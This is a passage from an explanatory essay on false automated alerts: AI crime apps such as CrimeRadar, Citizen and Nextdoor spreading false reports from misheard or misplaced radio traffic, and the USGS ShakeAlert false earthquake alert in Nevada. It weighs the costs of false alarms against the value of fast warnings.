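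Better speech recognition would prevent only some of these errors. In Frederick, Colorado, residents got an alert about a downtown fire that was really a training exercise. In Columbia, Missouri, CrimeRadar reported that a 17-year-old had been shot downtown. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* reports that the alert cited radio traffic from other counties, outside the city police's jurisdiction. A perfect transcript would still not have shown that the firefighters were practising or that the dispatches came from somewhere else.

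The cost-loss rule explains why people still act on such alerts. Avoiding a street takes a resident a few minutes, so even a small chance of a real shooting justifies it. But some people also call dispatchers to check the app's alerts, and a dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News that these calls can keep dispatchers from emergencies. The app's disclaimer tells users to verify alerts with official sources, so emergency dispatchers do some of the checking for a commercial product.

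Citizen, a similar app, does even less checking before it publishes alerts. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* cites three sources who said AI-written alerts went out before any employee had seen them. In one alert, "motor vehicle accident" became "murder vehicle accident". Staff corrected alerts and added details after users had already received them. Meanwhile, New York City was entering a more formal partnership with Citizen, which could make the app's alerts look more official than they are.

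Without these apps, some residents would have no information about a real danger until an official announcement. On one day in February 2026, CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area in Colorado, and Firehouse found that they included accurate accounts of medical emergencies, an assault and a roadside fire. None of this coverage gives an overall error rate, so the well-known mistakes don't show how reliable the apps are. Police sometimes withhold information for good reasons, such as privacy or an ongoing investigation, but not always. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suspects that people turn to the apps because they don't trust officials to tell them what they need to know.

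A better remedy than a ban would be to require more evidence for more serious claims. Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, has moved in this direction since its AI-powered alerts used an old online post to report an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder. It added checks for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires, and lets local agencies flag errors on a map. A report of shoplifting can probably go out with a disclaimer, but a report that somebody has shot a police officer should wait until a person has listened to the recording.

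### The false earthquake alert in Nevada

Official warnings can also be false, with or without AI. At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones received an alert about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. It came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) early warning system, which uses conventional software to detect earthquakes from ground sensors. The USGS cancelled the alert and posted a notice, quoted by 2 News Nevada (2025), that no such earthquake had occurred. The head of ShakeAlert's operations team told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert caused by something in the field.

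In January 2026, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gave a preliminary explanation. The system had misinterpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake:

- Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres.
- One had malfunctioned.
- One, in a city, had picked up local noise.

ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but they weren't sufficient. Five stations seemed to agree, but three of them shared a single fault, so the system had at most three independent signals, none of them from an earthquake. If the data had been real, the software would have been right to raise an alarm. A model that reports on Zone 7 from a broken sensor fails in the same way. Replacing the software with AI wouldn't have repaired the link to Reno.

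The USGS differs most clearly from CrimeRadar in how it followed up. It told the public that the earthquake hadn't happened and published a likely cause within six weeks. CrimeRadar and Nextdoor remove posts they find to be wrong. Dionne Waugh, a spokeswoman for the Boulder police, objects that removal doesn't tell people whether the event took place. Someone who saw "shooter at Town Hall" and later finds no post can't know whether the app corrected an error or the report expired, since CrimeRadar shows incidents for only two weeks.

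The USGS can't remove the risk of another false alert by waiting for more evidence, because a warning that arrives after the shaking is useless. It plans to change how the software recognises false triggers while still requiring extremely fast alerts. Taking cover for a minute disrupts most people very little, so the cost-loss rule supports sending earthquake alerts on fairly weak evidence. The rule gives less support for automatically stopping trains or shutting down a factory on the same alert, because a false alarm is much more expensive there and the operator may prefer to wait for data from another station.
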